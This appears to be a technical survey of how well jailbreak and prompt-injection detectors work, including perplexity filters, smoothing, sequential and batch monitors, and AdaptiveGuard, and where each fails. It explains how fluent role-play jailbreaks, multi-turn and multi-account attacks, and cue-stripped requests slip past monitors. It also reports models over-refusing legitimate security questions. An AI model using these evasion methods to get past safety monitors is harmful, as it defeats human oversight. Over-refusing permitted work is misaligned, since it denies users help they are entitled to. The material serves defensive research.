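A fluent attack is harmful because of what it asks for, which hardly changes how predictable its words are. Suppose a ten-token request for instructions has nine ordinary tokens at 3 nats each, and the last token names the thing to make. The prompt's perplexity is about 25 if that token is a common dish at 5 nats, about 27 if it is a weapon at 6 nats, and about 33 if it is a rare regional dish at 8 nats. A perplexity filter would therefore rank the request for the rare dish as the most suspicious.

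Windows and running totals don't solve this, because a fluent attack contains no improbable stretch of text. Detectors that compare embeddings respond to meaning, but they can still miss a harmful request about an everyday subject.

### Plain requests, fictions and scattered goals

A plain harmful request is a sentence or two of normal English with an openly stated goal. If a shift detector misses it, there is often no harm, because safety training includes many such requests and the model will probably refuse.

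An attacker can instead put the request inside a fiction, or tell the model to answer as a persona with different rules. The harmful content then appears as dialogue or as a detail of the plot. These prompts tend to be long. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts shared on Reddit, Discord and other sites, 1,405 of them jailbreaks. The jailbreaks averaged 555 tokens, about 1.5 times as long as the other prompts. Longer prompts tend to have lower perplexity, because the earlier text makes later tokens easier to predict. Most of the jailbreaks were also close in meaning to harmless role-play prompts, which makes them hard to detect by meaning.

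An attacker can also spread a goal over several turns of a conversation. Each request has a legitimate use, and only the combination serves the attacker. A filter that checks one message at a time has nothing to flag, whether it checks for improbable text or for harm. The attacker may even split the requests across different accounts. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), a system that groups similar conversations, revealed a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation broke the company's rules.

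### Six defences against fluent attacks

Pratap and colleagues tested six defences on attacks like these, using 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources and six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. They collected 13,800 records from 6,000 multi-turn conversations and from runs at different settings. Before looking at the results, they wrote down the assumption behind each defence and the pattern they expected if fluent attacks violated it. For the perplexity detector, they predicted almost no detections at any threshold.

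The detector flagged none of the 3,000 records, including 346 successful jailbreaks. These records are the same 100 prompts run on six models at five thresholds, so they provide less evidence than 3,000 independent tests would. A prompt that passes the strictest threshold also passes the other four, and its perplexity score need not depend on which model answers it. Zero detections among 100 prompts is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 3%, but even at that rate the detector would be useless against such attacks.

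The number of successful jailbreaks depends more on the models than on the detector. IBM's Granite 4.1 and Microsoft's Phi-4 produced 315 of the 346, and two other models produced none.

The audit's detector was a ratio test on ten-token windows. It lacked the trained classifier that Alon and Kamfonas added, but that classifier had also missed handwritten jailbreaks. A more serious gap is that every prompt in the audit was fluent, so the audit does not show that the detector could catch any attack. Google's test on emails partly fills this gap, because its perplexity filter caught unreadable attacks but no others.

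Smoothing and erasing defences fail for a related reason: they assume an attack has a fragile or removable part. SmoothLLM makes ten copies of the prompt, changes random characters in each and follows the majority of the answers. A few wrong letters can ruin an optimised suffix, but a role-play prompt keeps its meaning despite typing errors. Semantic smoothing paraphrases the prompt, which preserves its meaning and therefore the attack. Self-denoised smoothing hides 30% of the tokens and has the model fill the gaps, which tends to restore the original. Erase-and-check deletes text from the end and runs a safety filter on the rest, to try to expose a bare harmful request. The attack success rate was 13.2% whether it deleted 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt, compared with 13.3% with no defence.

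Average attack success rates ranged from 10.7% to 16.0% with the three smoothing defences. Pratap and colleagues conclude that a defence can make a model less safe, citing mainly Phi-4, whose rate rose from 24% to 38% under SmoothLLM. But Phi-4's rate also fell from 24% to 11% with the perplexity detector, which flagged nothing and so cannot have protected it. Changes of this size evidently happen for reasons other than the defence. The audit is therefore good evidence that these defences did little against fluent attacks, but weak evidence that they did harm.

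### Conversations with no harmful turn

The sixth defence, a sequential monitor, is designed to catch goals spread over several turns. The audit's version scores each turn by how much more typical it is of an attack than of a harmless conversation, then keeps a CUSUM running total of the scores over turns instead of tokens.

If the threshold is 3 and four polite turns score 0.4, −0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, the running total, which can't fall below 0, goes from 0.4 to 0, 0.5 and 0.8, so it never triggers an alarm. Under certain conditions, no rule detects a change faster, but one of those conditions is that scores rise on average once an attack begins, which doesn't happen if every turn looks harmless.

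Pratap and colleagues ran 1,000 four-turn conversations on each model with the monitor active:

| Model | Successful attacks, single prompt, no defence | Successful attacks, four turns, monitor active | Conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-r1 | 0% | 75.7% | 12.7% |
| Granite 4.1 | 56% | 59.9% | 17.6% |
| Phi-4 | 24% | 56.1% | 7.3% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0% | 34.9% | 17.9% |
| Gemma 4 | 0% | 21.0% | 26.8% |
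| OLMo 3.1 | 0% | 5.0% | 0.6% |

A model that refuses every single-prompt jailbreak can still be very weak against attacks spread over a conversation. The audit didn't run the conversations without the monitor, so it can't show how many attacks the monitor prevented.

The monitor flagged 306 of the 2,526 successful attacks (12.1%) and 523 of the other 3,474 conversations (15.1%). The researchers report the second figure as its false positive rate. Taken at face value, the monitor did worse than flagging conversations at random would have.

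However, the researchers calculated the attack success rate over all 6,000 conversations, so the other 3,474 appear to be failed attacks rather than chats with ordinary users, and flagging a failed attack is not a mistake. An attacker who asks too openly is more likely to be refused and to set off the alarm, which could explain why the monitor flagged failed attacks slightly more often. If an alarm also ended the conversation, some of the 523 flagged conversations may be attacks that the monitor stopped. The detection rate is still very low, but the 15.1% does not measure how often the monitor would interrupt harmless conversations.

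The monitor's developers reported a 93% success rate on their own benchmark. Pratap and colleagues attribute the difference to that benchmark, where the individual steps looked more suspicious, but their own auditing choices may also have contributed. The developers described a monitor that reads the whole conversation so far but didn't specify how to accumulate evidence, so the auditors added the running total. In half of the conversations, they also scored the turns with a keyword search, which is likely to miss polite wording, and they don't report those results separately.

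Combining separate scores for each question can miss evidence in how the questions occur together. Suppose each of four questions occurs in 1% of benign conversations and 2% of attacks. Each question is twice as likely in an attack, and multiplying the four ratios gives 16. But if all four occur together in 1% of attacks and only 0.01% of benign conversations, the correct ratio is 100. If students of the subject often ask all four, so that they occur together in 0.5% of benign conversations, the correct ratio is only 2. A monitor has to consider the whole conversation to tell these cases apart.

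### Conspicuous words in the test data

Many published detection rates come from collections of harmful requests that are easier to recognise than a careful attacker's prompts. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) found that two of the most widely used collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, rely heavily on words such as "steal" and phrases such as "without getting caught" that make a harmful purpose obvious. When they removed these cues but kept the purpose, models that had refused nearly all the requests complied with most of them.

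The collections are also repetitive. Golchin and Wetter measured how similar the requests in each collection are to one another and compared the results with those for GSM8K, a set of school math problems. At a similarity threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench's 520 requests had no near-duplicate, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large GSM8K sample. Even at a threshold of 0.95, more than 45% of AdvBench requests had a near-duplicate. HarmBench was much less repetitive, with 16% duplicates at 0.85, but its comparison sample had only 3.5%.

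Golchin and Wetter argue that real attackers rarely use such open language. This is plausible for skilled attackers, but word counts from test collections cannot show what people type. They also expect a realistic attack both to look benign and to differ from everyday prompts. These requirements conflict, because an attack that looks benign enough may not differ from everyday prompts in any way a detector can measure.

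How much a test collection's repeated cues and uniform style affect a published detection rate depends on the detector. A perplexity filter that catches optimised suffixes responds to the suffix, so cues in the request before it matter little. A detector fitted to harmful examples may learn the cues and miss requests that lack them. A distance-based detector may flag requests because they share the collection's style. With all of these detectors, repetition makes a test look larger than it is, because catching twenty versions of one request is little better evidence than catching one.

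In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested whether detectors react to style. Their supervised probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the training collections, but a simple program that counts words and short phrases did nearly as well. The researchers then replaced the harmful part of each request with something innocent and kept the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. A probe for Llama-3.1-8B flagged 79% of the harmless versions of AdvBench requests. When they also reworded these harmless versions, the probe flagged only 4%, so it had evidently learned how AdvBench phrases its requests.

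Probes from that study also failed on unfamiliar datasets. After training on one set of forbidden questions, they recognised at most 15% of AdvBench requests on any of seven models. More varied training data seem to reduce the problem without removing it. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) used 18 datasets of attacks and harmless prompts. A probe for Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.997 on new prompts from familiar datasets. When Fomin held out each dataset in turn for testing, the AUROC fell to 0.912. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset with 96.6% accuracy, so a detector can easily use the source of a prompt as a shortcut.

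These results are a reason for caution about *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026), which reports that jailbreaks can be reliably separated from benign prompts in a model's early layers. The paper took its training and test jailbreaks from the same public collection.

### Harmless prompts that look dangerous

Harmless prompts can contain the same cues. Wang and colleagues found that their probes flagged between 40% and 80% of the safe questions in XSTest. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) lists 18 kinds of harmless prompt that appear dangerous, including fiction, satire, historical discussion, professional questions, and prompts that use figures of speech or words with two meanings.

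Training on labelled examples can reduce this error considerably. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports a safety classifier that wrongly flags only 4.8% of XSTest's safe questions. A defence can look harmless in tests that contain no difficult cases. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), two defences led to refusals of less than 1% of ordinary science, mathematics and coding questions, but raised the refusal rate on XSTest by 8 and 16 percentage points.

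Harmless prompts can resemble attacks in form as well as in wording. A teacher who asks a chatbot to speak as Napoleon uses the same device as an attacker who invents a persona. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested harmless requests framed with role-plays, personas and hypothetical cases, and a model with eight billion parameters refused them 17.5% of the time. In real traffic, Anthropic found that its classifiers had sometimes flagged programming questions about security, conversations about combat in Dungeons & Dragons, and résumés, because of the personal information in them.

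Security work is the clearest example of why harmful and harmless prompts overlap. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, studied 2,390 prompts from a competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the prompts served a legitimate purpose, but three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them (evasive answers count as refusals). The models refused 43.8% of requests for help securing a system and 34.3% of requests to analyse malicious software, but none about reading logs.

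The models refused 30.5% of prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest. The prompts in the two groups differ, so those with the suspicious words may have contained more sensitive requests, although the researchers call the groups equivalent in meaning. Words alone predicted refusals poorly, with an AUROC of 0.57, while embeddings reached 0.83. The models were therefore probably reacting to a broad range of related meanings that includes both attack and defence.

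Students who said they were authorised were refused more often, 21.8% of the time compared with 11.6% for the others. To compare the same tasks, the researchers removed the claim of authorisation from the prompts, and refusals fell to 13.7%. Their most striking figure, a 50% refusal rate for prompts with both a claim of authorisation and a suspicious word, is much less reliable because the other percentages imply that the group contained only about ten prompts.

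These refusals came from the models' own training, but the same ambiguity affects detectors. A defender and an attacker may use identical words to ask how a piece of malicious software survives a restart. A detector that uses only the text cannot treat them differently, and the total variation bound limits what any such detector can achieve when this happens often. A claim of authorisation adds little because an attacker can copy it. Better evidence has to come from outside the prompt, such as a verified account or a record of what the person is allowed to do.

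### When narrow traffic makes a fluent attack unusual

An attack written in ordinary English can still be unusual for a particular system. Suppose 30% of attacks use role-play. If 1 in 10,000 harmless messages to an airline's booking assistant uses role-play, it is 3,000 times as common in attacks as in harmless messages. If 1 in 20 harmless messages to a general assistant uses role-play, it is only 6 times as common in attacks.

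The choice of reference may also explain why two findings seem to conflict. In the paper that introduced MTK, simple embedding distances identified the DAN role-play almost perfectly, while Shen and colleagues found that most jailbreaks were close to regular prompts. Their regular prompts came largely from prompt-sharing websites, where role-play is common. A template that stands out among short questions and instructions can be quite normal among prompts from those sites.

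An airline's detector could flag all three kinds of request, because a plain question about weapons, a long story with a persona, and the first innocent chemistry question of a scattered attack are all off-topic. To do so, it has to measure subject or style rather than perplexity. It will also stop harmless off-topic messages, but that may matter little to the airline, since a booking assistant can politely decline to discuss chemistry.

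Narrow traffic helps a detector much less when the harmful goal is within the system's own subject. A caller who wants another passenger's travel details can ask for them in the same words as a passenger who has lost a booking. A detector fitted to a security company's logs would learn that questions about malicious software are normal. An attacker who knows the system's purpose can also try to disguise an unrelated request as a typical one. It is unknown how much the need for this disguise would hinder the attacker, because none of the shift-detector tests described so far used logs from a narrow system.

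A detector for a general assistant has no narrow range of normal traffic to compare prompts with. When Anthropic analysed a million conversations with Claude, the largest category, web and mobile app development, made up just over 10%. Education made up more than 7% and business nearly 6%, and the thousands of smaller groups included dream interpretation, crossword hints, football analysis and disaster preparedness. A detector fitted to this traffic has to accept fiction, chemistry homework and questions about hacking as normal, and fluent attacks use these same subjects and forms.

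## False alarms, thresholds and watching traffic in batches

A detector that does well in a test can still be unusable on a busy service. Test sets often contain similar numbers of attacks and benign prompts, but in real traffic attacks may be thousands of times rarer than benign prompts. Even a very low false positive rate can then produce far more false alarms than detected attacks.

### The base rate of attacks

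Suppose a service receives one million prompts a day, and 100 of them are attacks. A detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1% flags 90 of the attacks and about 1,000 of the 999,900 benign prompts. Its precision, the share of flagged prompts that are real attacks, is only about 8%.

Precision depends on the base rate, π, which is the share of all prompts that are attacks:

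real flags / false flags = (π / (1 − π)) × (true positive rate / false positive rate).

In the example, the detector is 900 times as likely to flag an attack as a benign prompt, but benign prompts are 9,999 times as common. For half of the flagged prompts to be attacks, the first ratio would also have to be 9,999. If the detector still caught 90% of attacks, its false positive rate could be no higher than 0.009%. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to tools that predict violent crime, where a base rate of 3% requires a ratio of at least 32.

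AUROC does not depend on the base rate, so it does not reflect this problem. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) describes a hypothetical defence that stops 90% of attacks and passes 99% of harmless interactions. Its precision is 47.6% if 1% of interactions are attacks and 8.3% if 0.1% are.

A stricter threshold raises precision but misses more attacks. Applied to the same million prompts, the detection rates reported for MTK on optimised suffixes would give these results:

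| False positive rate | Attacks caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 93 | 50,000 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 74 | 10,000 | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 19 | 1,000 | 1.9% |

Detectors can differ greatly at such strict thresholds. Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025), in *PromptShield*, trained a classifier to detect prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in the data a model processes. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it caught 65.3% of the attacks in their own benchmark, while the best earlier detector, PromptGuard, caught 9.4%.

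### Blocking, checking again and logging

How many false alarms a service can tolerate depends on what it does with a flagged prompt. If it blocks the prompt, a false positive rate of 0.1% means that a user who sends 20 harmless prompts a day has about a 2% chance of at least one refusal that day.

Blocking is more disruptive for agents, models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as a calendar or a banking system. One task may involve many tool outputs, and a single false alarm can stop it. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) audited 15 prompt-injection detectors on tool outputs that were certain to be harmless because they came from replaying correct tool calls with no attack present. ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% of the outputs in one benchmark, which would have stopped 69.1% of the tasks. Another detector gave its highest possible score to a message confirming a password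 change.

A cascade like Anthropic's tolerates many more false alarms in its first stage, because they lead only to a second check. Suppose the first detector catches 95 of the 100 attacks and flags 1% of benign prompts, or about 10,000. If the second check flags 90% of those attacks and 1% of those benign prompts, about 86 attacks and 100 benign prompts remain flagged, and precision rises to 46%. The defender has to measure the second check's error rates on prompts that the first detector flags, because these are likely to be harder to classify than average.

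A service can also log the flag and let the prompt through, so the limit is the time available for review rather than the number of users refused. At two minutes per flag, the 1,090 daily flags in the first example would occupy four or five full-time reviewers. Logging cannot prevent harm from the logged prompt, but it can reveal repeated flags on one account. With a false positive rate of 0.1% and independent errors, three or more false alarms among an account's 20 prompts would occur in about one in a million accounts. Errors are rarely independent, though, because someone who writes in a language the detector handles badly may trigger it repeatedly.

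A defender can also raise the base rate by checking only where an attack would matter most, for example when an agent is about to transfer money. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* recommends this for high-value decisions, where a false alarm may require no more than a confirmation call.

### Setting a threshold on held-out traffic

The defender can again set the threshold at a quantile of benign scores, but low false positive rates require large samples. If the target rate is 0.1% and the sample has 1,000 prompts, a single prompt determines the threshold. With 10,000 prompts, about ten determine it, and the actual false positive rate could still plausibly be between 0.05% and 0.17%. The defender must also keep these prompts out of the detector's training data, because a detector usually scores its training examples as more normal than new ones.

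Even a well-set threshold goes out of date when legitimate use changes. A service may launch in another country, attract programmers, connect its model to new tools or start accepting pasted documents. Each change brings harmless prompts that the held-out sample did not cover. Users may also paste text written by other language models, and a two-sided typicality test might flag that text as too predictable.

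In Liu's audit, ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but 30.1% and 66.9% of harmless tool outputs in the two agent benchmarks. If tool outputs grew to 2% of a million daily inputs, a 30% false-alarm rate on them would produce 6,000 false alarms a day. Liu audited safety classifiers, but a shift detector should be at least as prone to these false alarms because it flags whatever is unfamiliar.

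Setting a new threshold on recent traffic restores the false positive rate, but it may leave the detector unable to catch attacks. PIGuard, another detector in the audit, wrongly flagged 29.5% of harmless outputs in one agent benchmark at its default threshold. With a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless outputs, it caught only 2.1% of attacks. At the same false positive rate, it caught 95.1% of attacks on a different benchmark, whose inputs had been in its training data. If harmless and malicious inputs receive similar scores, the detector itself has to change.

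Recent traffic may also contain attacks. Suppose the defender resets the threshold every day to flag the 1,000 highest scores in a million prompts. If 2,000 of those prompts are attacks and all of them score above the benign prompts, half of the attacks fall below the new threshold.

### AdaptiveGuard

Instead of only moving the threshold, a defender can keep training the detector. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, developed such a system after working with Transurban, a toll-road company with a customer-service chatbot. It uses GPT-2 to classify prompts as safe or unsafe and also looks for unfamiliar prompts:

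1. It computes a vector for each prompt from GPT-2's hidden states.
2. It measures the Mahalanobis distance to the average safe prompt and to the average unsafe prompt, and keeps the smaller distance.
3. If this distance exceeds a threshold, it treats the prompt as unfamiliar.
4. It uses the unfamiliar prompt to update a small set of additional weights in the classifier.

AdaptiveGuard was trained on data that included 17,176 jailbreaks, from which it learned to separate jailbreaks from plainly worded prompts. It is therefore not a pure shift detector.

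Yang and colleagues tested it on 1,050 jailbreaks of ten types and 954 plainly worded prompts, of which 314 were safe and 640 unsafe. They report that it flagged 95.5% of the jailbreaks as unfamiliar, with a precision of 96.8%. These figures imply that it also flagged about 3.5% of the plain prompts. The threshold was the 99th percentile of distances in the training data, so the expected rate was 1%. Testing the threshold on a held-out sample would have revealed this kind of gap.

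The precision is also high because more than half of the test prompts were jailbreaks. If AdaptiveGuard had the same error rates on the service with 100 attacks a day, it would flag about 95 attacks and 35,000 benign prompts daily, so fewer than 0.3% of the prompts it flagged would be attacks.

The detector learned new attacks quickly. The researchers fed it flagged jailbreaks one at a time and tested it on 50 others of the same type. It reached its best detection rate after 2 to 38 updates, with a median of 2. LlamaGuard, updated in the same way, needed a median of 4 updates. Requests in Base64 or Zulu took longer to learn than role-play templates.

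After the updates, AdaptiveGuard had an F1 score of 85% on the plain prompts, compared with 80% for the larger LlamaGuard model. The researchers conclude that it forgot little, but the score is hard to interpret because two thirds of these prompts were unsafe. If F1 treats unsafe prompts as the class to find, a system that blocked everything would also score 80%. A version that updated all of GPT-2's weights scored almost exactly that, so it may have learned to block nearly every prompt. The false positive rate would show whether it did.

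The larger risk is learning from wrong labels. In the experiment, AdaptiveGuard learned only from jailbreaks that it had correctly identified, all labelled "unsafe". On a real service, most unfamiliar prompts would be harmless. If customers began pasting invoices in a new format and the system labelled the first few unsafe, a handful of updates might teach it to block all such invoices. An attacker could also disrupt the service by sending harmless prompts that look strange. A person or a stronger model should therefore check the labels before the system learns from them. Because the system needs so few examples, reviewers could group similar flagged prompts and check several from each group.

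### Testing many prompts together

Batch monitoring tests whether a collection of prompts, such as the last 1,000, differs from benign traffic. Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, found that an automated attack could get past strong defences that classify each exchange separately, but triggered many flags in the process, which a batch monitor might detect.

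The usual tool is a two-sample test, which compares a new batch of prompts with a reference sample of benign ones and estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one observed. *Failing Loudly* (2018) describes the standard procedure, which reduces each input to a few numbers and then compares the two sets of numbers.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares single scores. For every possible score x, it computes the share of each sample at or below x, written F(x), and finds the largest gap:

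D = max over x of |F_batch(x) − F_reference(x)|.

Suppose 10% of reference prompts and 16% of a batch score above 0.5, and the gap is largest at that score, so D is 0.06. With a very large reference sample and a batch of 1,000, chance produces a gap above 0.043 only 5% of the time, so the shift is probably real. With a batch of 100, that limit rises to 0.136, and a gap of 0.06 could easily be chance.

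Another test, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), works on whole embeddings. It adds the average similarity within the batch to the average similarity within the reference, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the two. The result is near zero if both samples come from the same distribution. The tester then pools the samples, splits them at random many times and recalculates MMD for each split to see how large it can get by chance.

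Pooling scores across a batch reveals differences that are hard to detect in single prompts. If every score in a batch rises by 0.2 standard deviations, a detector that judges one prompt at a time has an AUROC of only 0.56. But the average of 1,000 scores normally varies by about 0.03 standard deviations, so the same rise is more than six times the normal variation.

Most of this method comes from work on other kinds of data. *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv, NeurIPS 2023) describes a method for monitoring image classifiers. For each of ten confidence levels, the method calculates a minimum share of normal images that should reach that level. It raises an alarm if the shares in a new window fall far enough below these minimums. Because it calculates the minimums in advance, it doesn't have to compare every window with the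 whole reference sample, which made it about 100,000 times faster than the best earlier method. It also detected shifts better overall.

### Dilution by benign traffic

The example above assumed that every prompt in the batch had shifted. If only a share ε of the prompts are attacks, and attacks score δ standard deviations higher than benign prompts, the average of n scores rises by about

ε × δ × √n

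times its normal variation. With δ = 3, the batch sizes needed for a rise of five times the normal variation are:

| Share of attacks | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 278 |
| 1% | 28,000 |
| 0.01% | 278 million |

Detecting attacks that are ten times rarer requires a batch a hundred times as large. At 100 attacks per million prompts, a monitor that tracks average scores would need about nine months of traffic.

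Counting extreme scores works better when attacks are rare but conspicuous. The detector in the first example produces about 1,000 false alarms a day, and that count normally varies by about 32. The 90 real flags raise the total by nearly three times the normal variation. But a rise in the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.11% would add about as many flags, so the monitor would need extremely stable benign traffic.

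*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) simulates dilution using one classifier's scores. A KS test on the latest 100 scores detected the change reliably only when attacks made up at least 20% of traffic. CUSUM, which accumulates evidence over time, detected a 4% share after about 930 prompts, but that is still 400 times the share in the worked example.

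A test can also detect attacks more reliably by learning which features to compare. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety*, presented at ICML 2026, applies this idea to a model's hidden states. The test needs an attack-free reference but no examples of attacks. It returns an anomaly score and the features that distinguish the batch, so a reviewer can see what changed. On a collection of jailbreaks for Llama 3, it detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests.

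The features also separated jailbreaks into direct requests and requests inside a larger scaffold. These groups differ along nearly perpendicular directions in the hidden states, which the paper presents as evidence against a single direction controlling refusal. But the same two groups appear in benign data, so the features may partly describe how people build prompts rather than whether the prompts are harmful.

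Another remedy is to form batches in which attacks make up a larger share of the prompts. If all 100 attacks come from one account that sends 200 prompts, half of that account's traffic is malicious. Attackers can avoid this by using many accounts, so Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, group requests by meaning rather than by account. Their monitor gives each request a suspicion score and places it in a cluster of similar requests from all users. When a cluster contains enough suspicious requests, a language model reads them together.

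The researchers tested it on simulated cyberattacks split across accounts. With 100 benign conversations for every malicious one, it detected 65.8% of attack campaigns while refusing something in 1.47% of benign conversations. A monitor that judged each conversation separately detected 55% at the same false positive rate. With only ten benign conversations per malicious one, the grouping monitor detected 81% to 87% of campaigns, at false positive rates of 2.4% to 3.1%. Grouping helps, but these false positive rates are high, and attacks may be much rarer in real traffic.

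### Limits of a batch alarm

A batch alarm shows that traffic has changed, but not necessarily because of an attack. With a million prompts, a harmless shift of 0.005 standard deviations in the mean is five times the mean's standard error. *Test for non-negligible adverse shifts* (2021) therefore proposes testing whether new data are substantially worse than the reference rather than merely different.

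Changes of subject often cause false alarms. When Leong replaced uniform benign traffic with a mixture that included code, creative writing and longer conversations, the KS monitor's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the threshold on the mixture reduced it to 2.6%. For CUSUM, the false alarm rate was near 6% in one run of this experiment and 100% in the other. Monitors that use hidden states can have the same weakness. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a probe on an early layer was better at separating two harmless collections (AUROC 0.866) than at separating harmful prompts from benign ones (0.643).

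The alarm also doesn't identify which prompts are attacks. If ten of 1,000 prompts are attacks, an operator who blocks the whole batch refuses 990 harmless ones. Picking out the ten highest-scoring prompts relies on the single-prompt detector, which may already have missed the attacks. Clusters and distinguishing features narrow the search, but someone still has to examine the prompts.

Pooling scores doesn't help if the attack has already fooled the detector that produces them. Leong streamed 22 suffix attacks that had made one classifier rate harmful requests as safe, and a monitor of that classifier's scores missed them in 38 of 40 runs.

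Finally, batch monitoring works poorly against a single jailbreak that succeeds on the first attempt. One prompt hardly changes any statistic, and the attacker has the answer before the window fills. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which is about attempts to copy a model by collecting its answers, notes that existing batch defences probably detect such campaigns only in hindsight. The operator can then close the accounts and train the classifiers on the new attack, but the attacker keeps the answers already collected.
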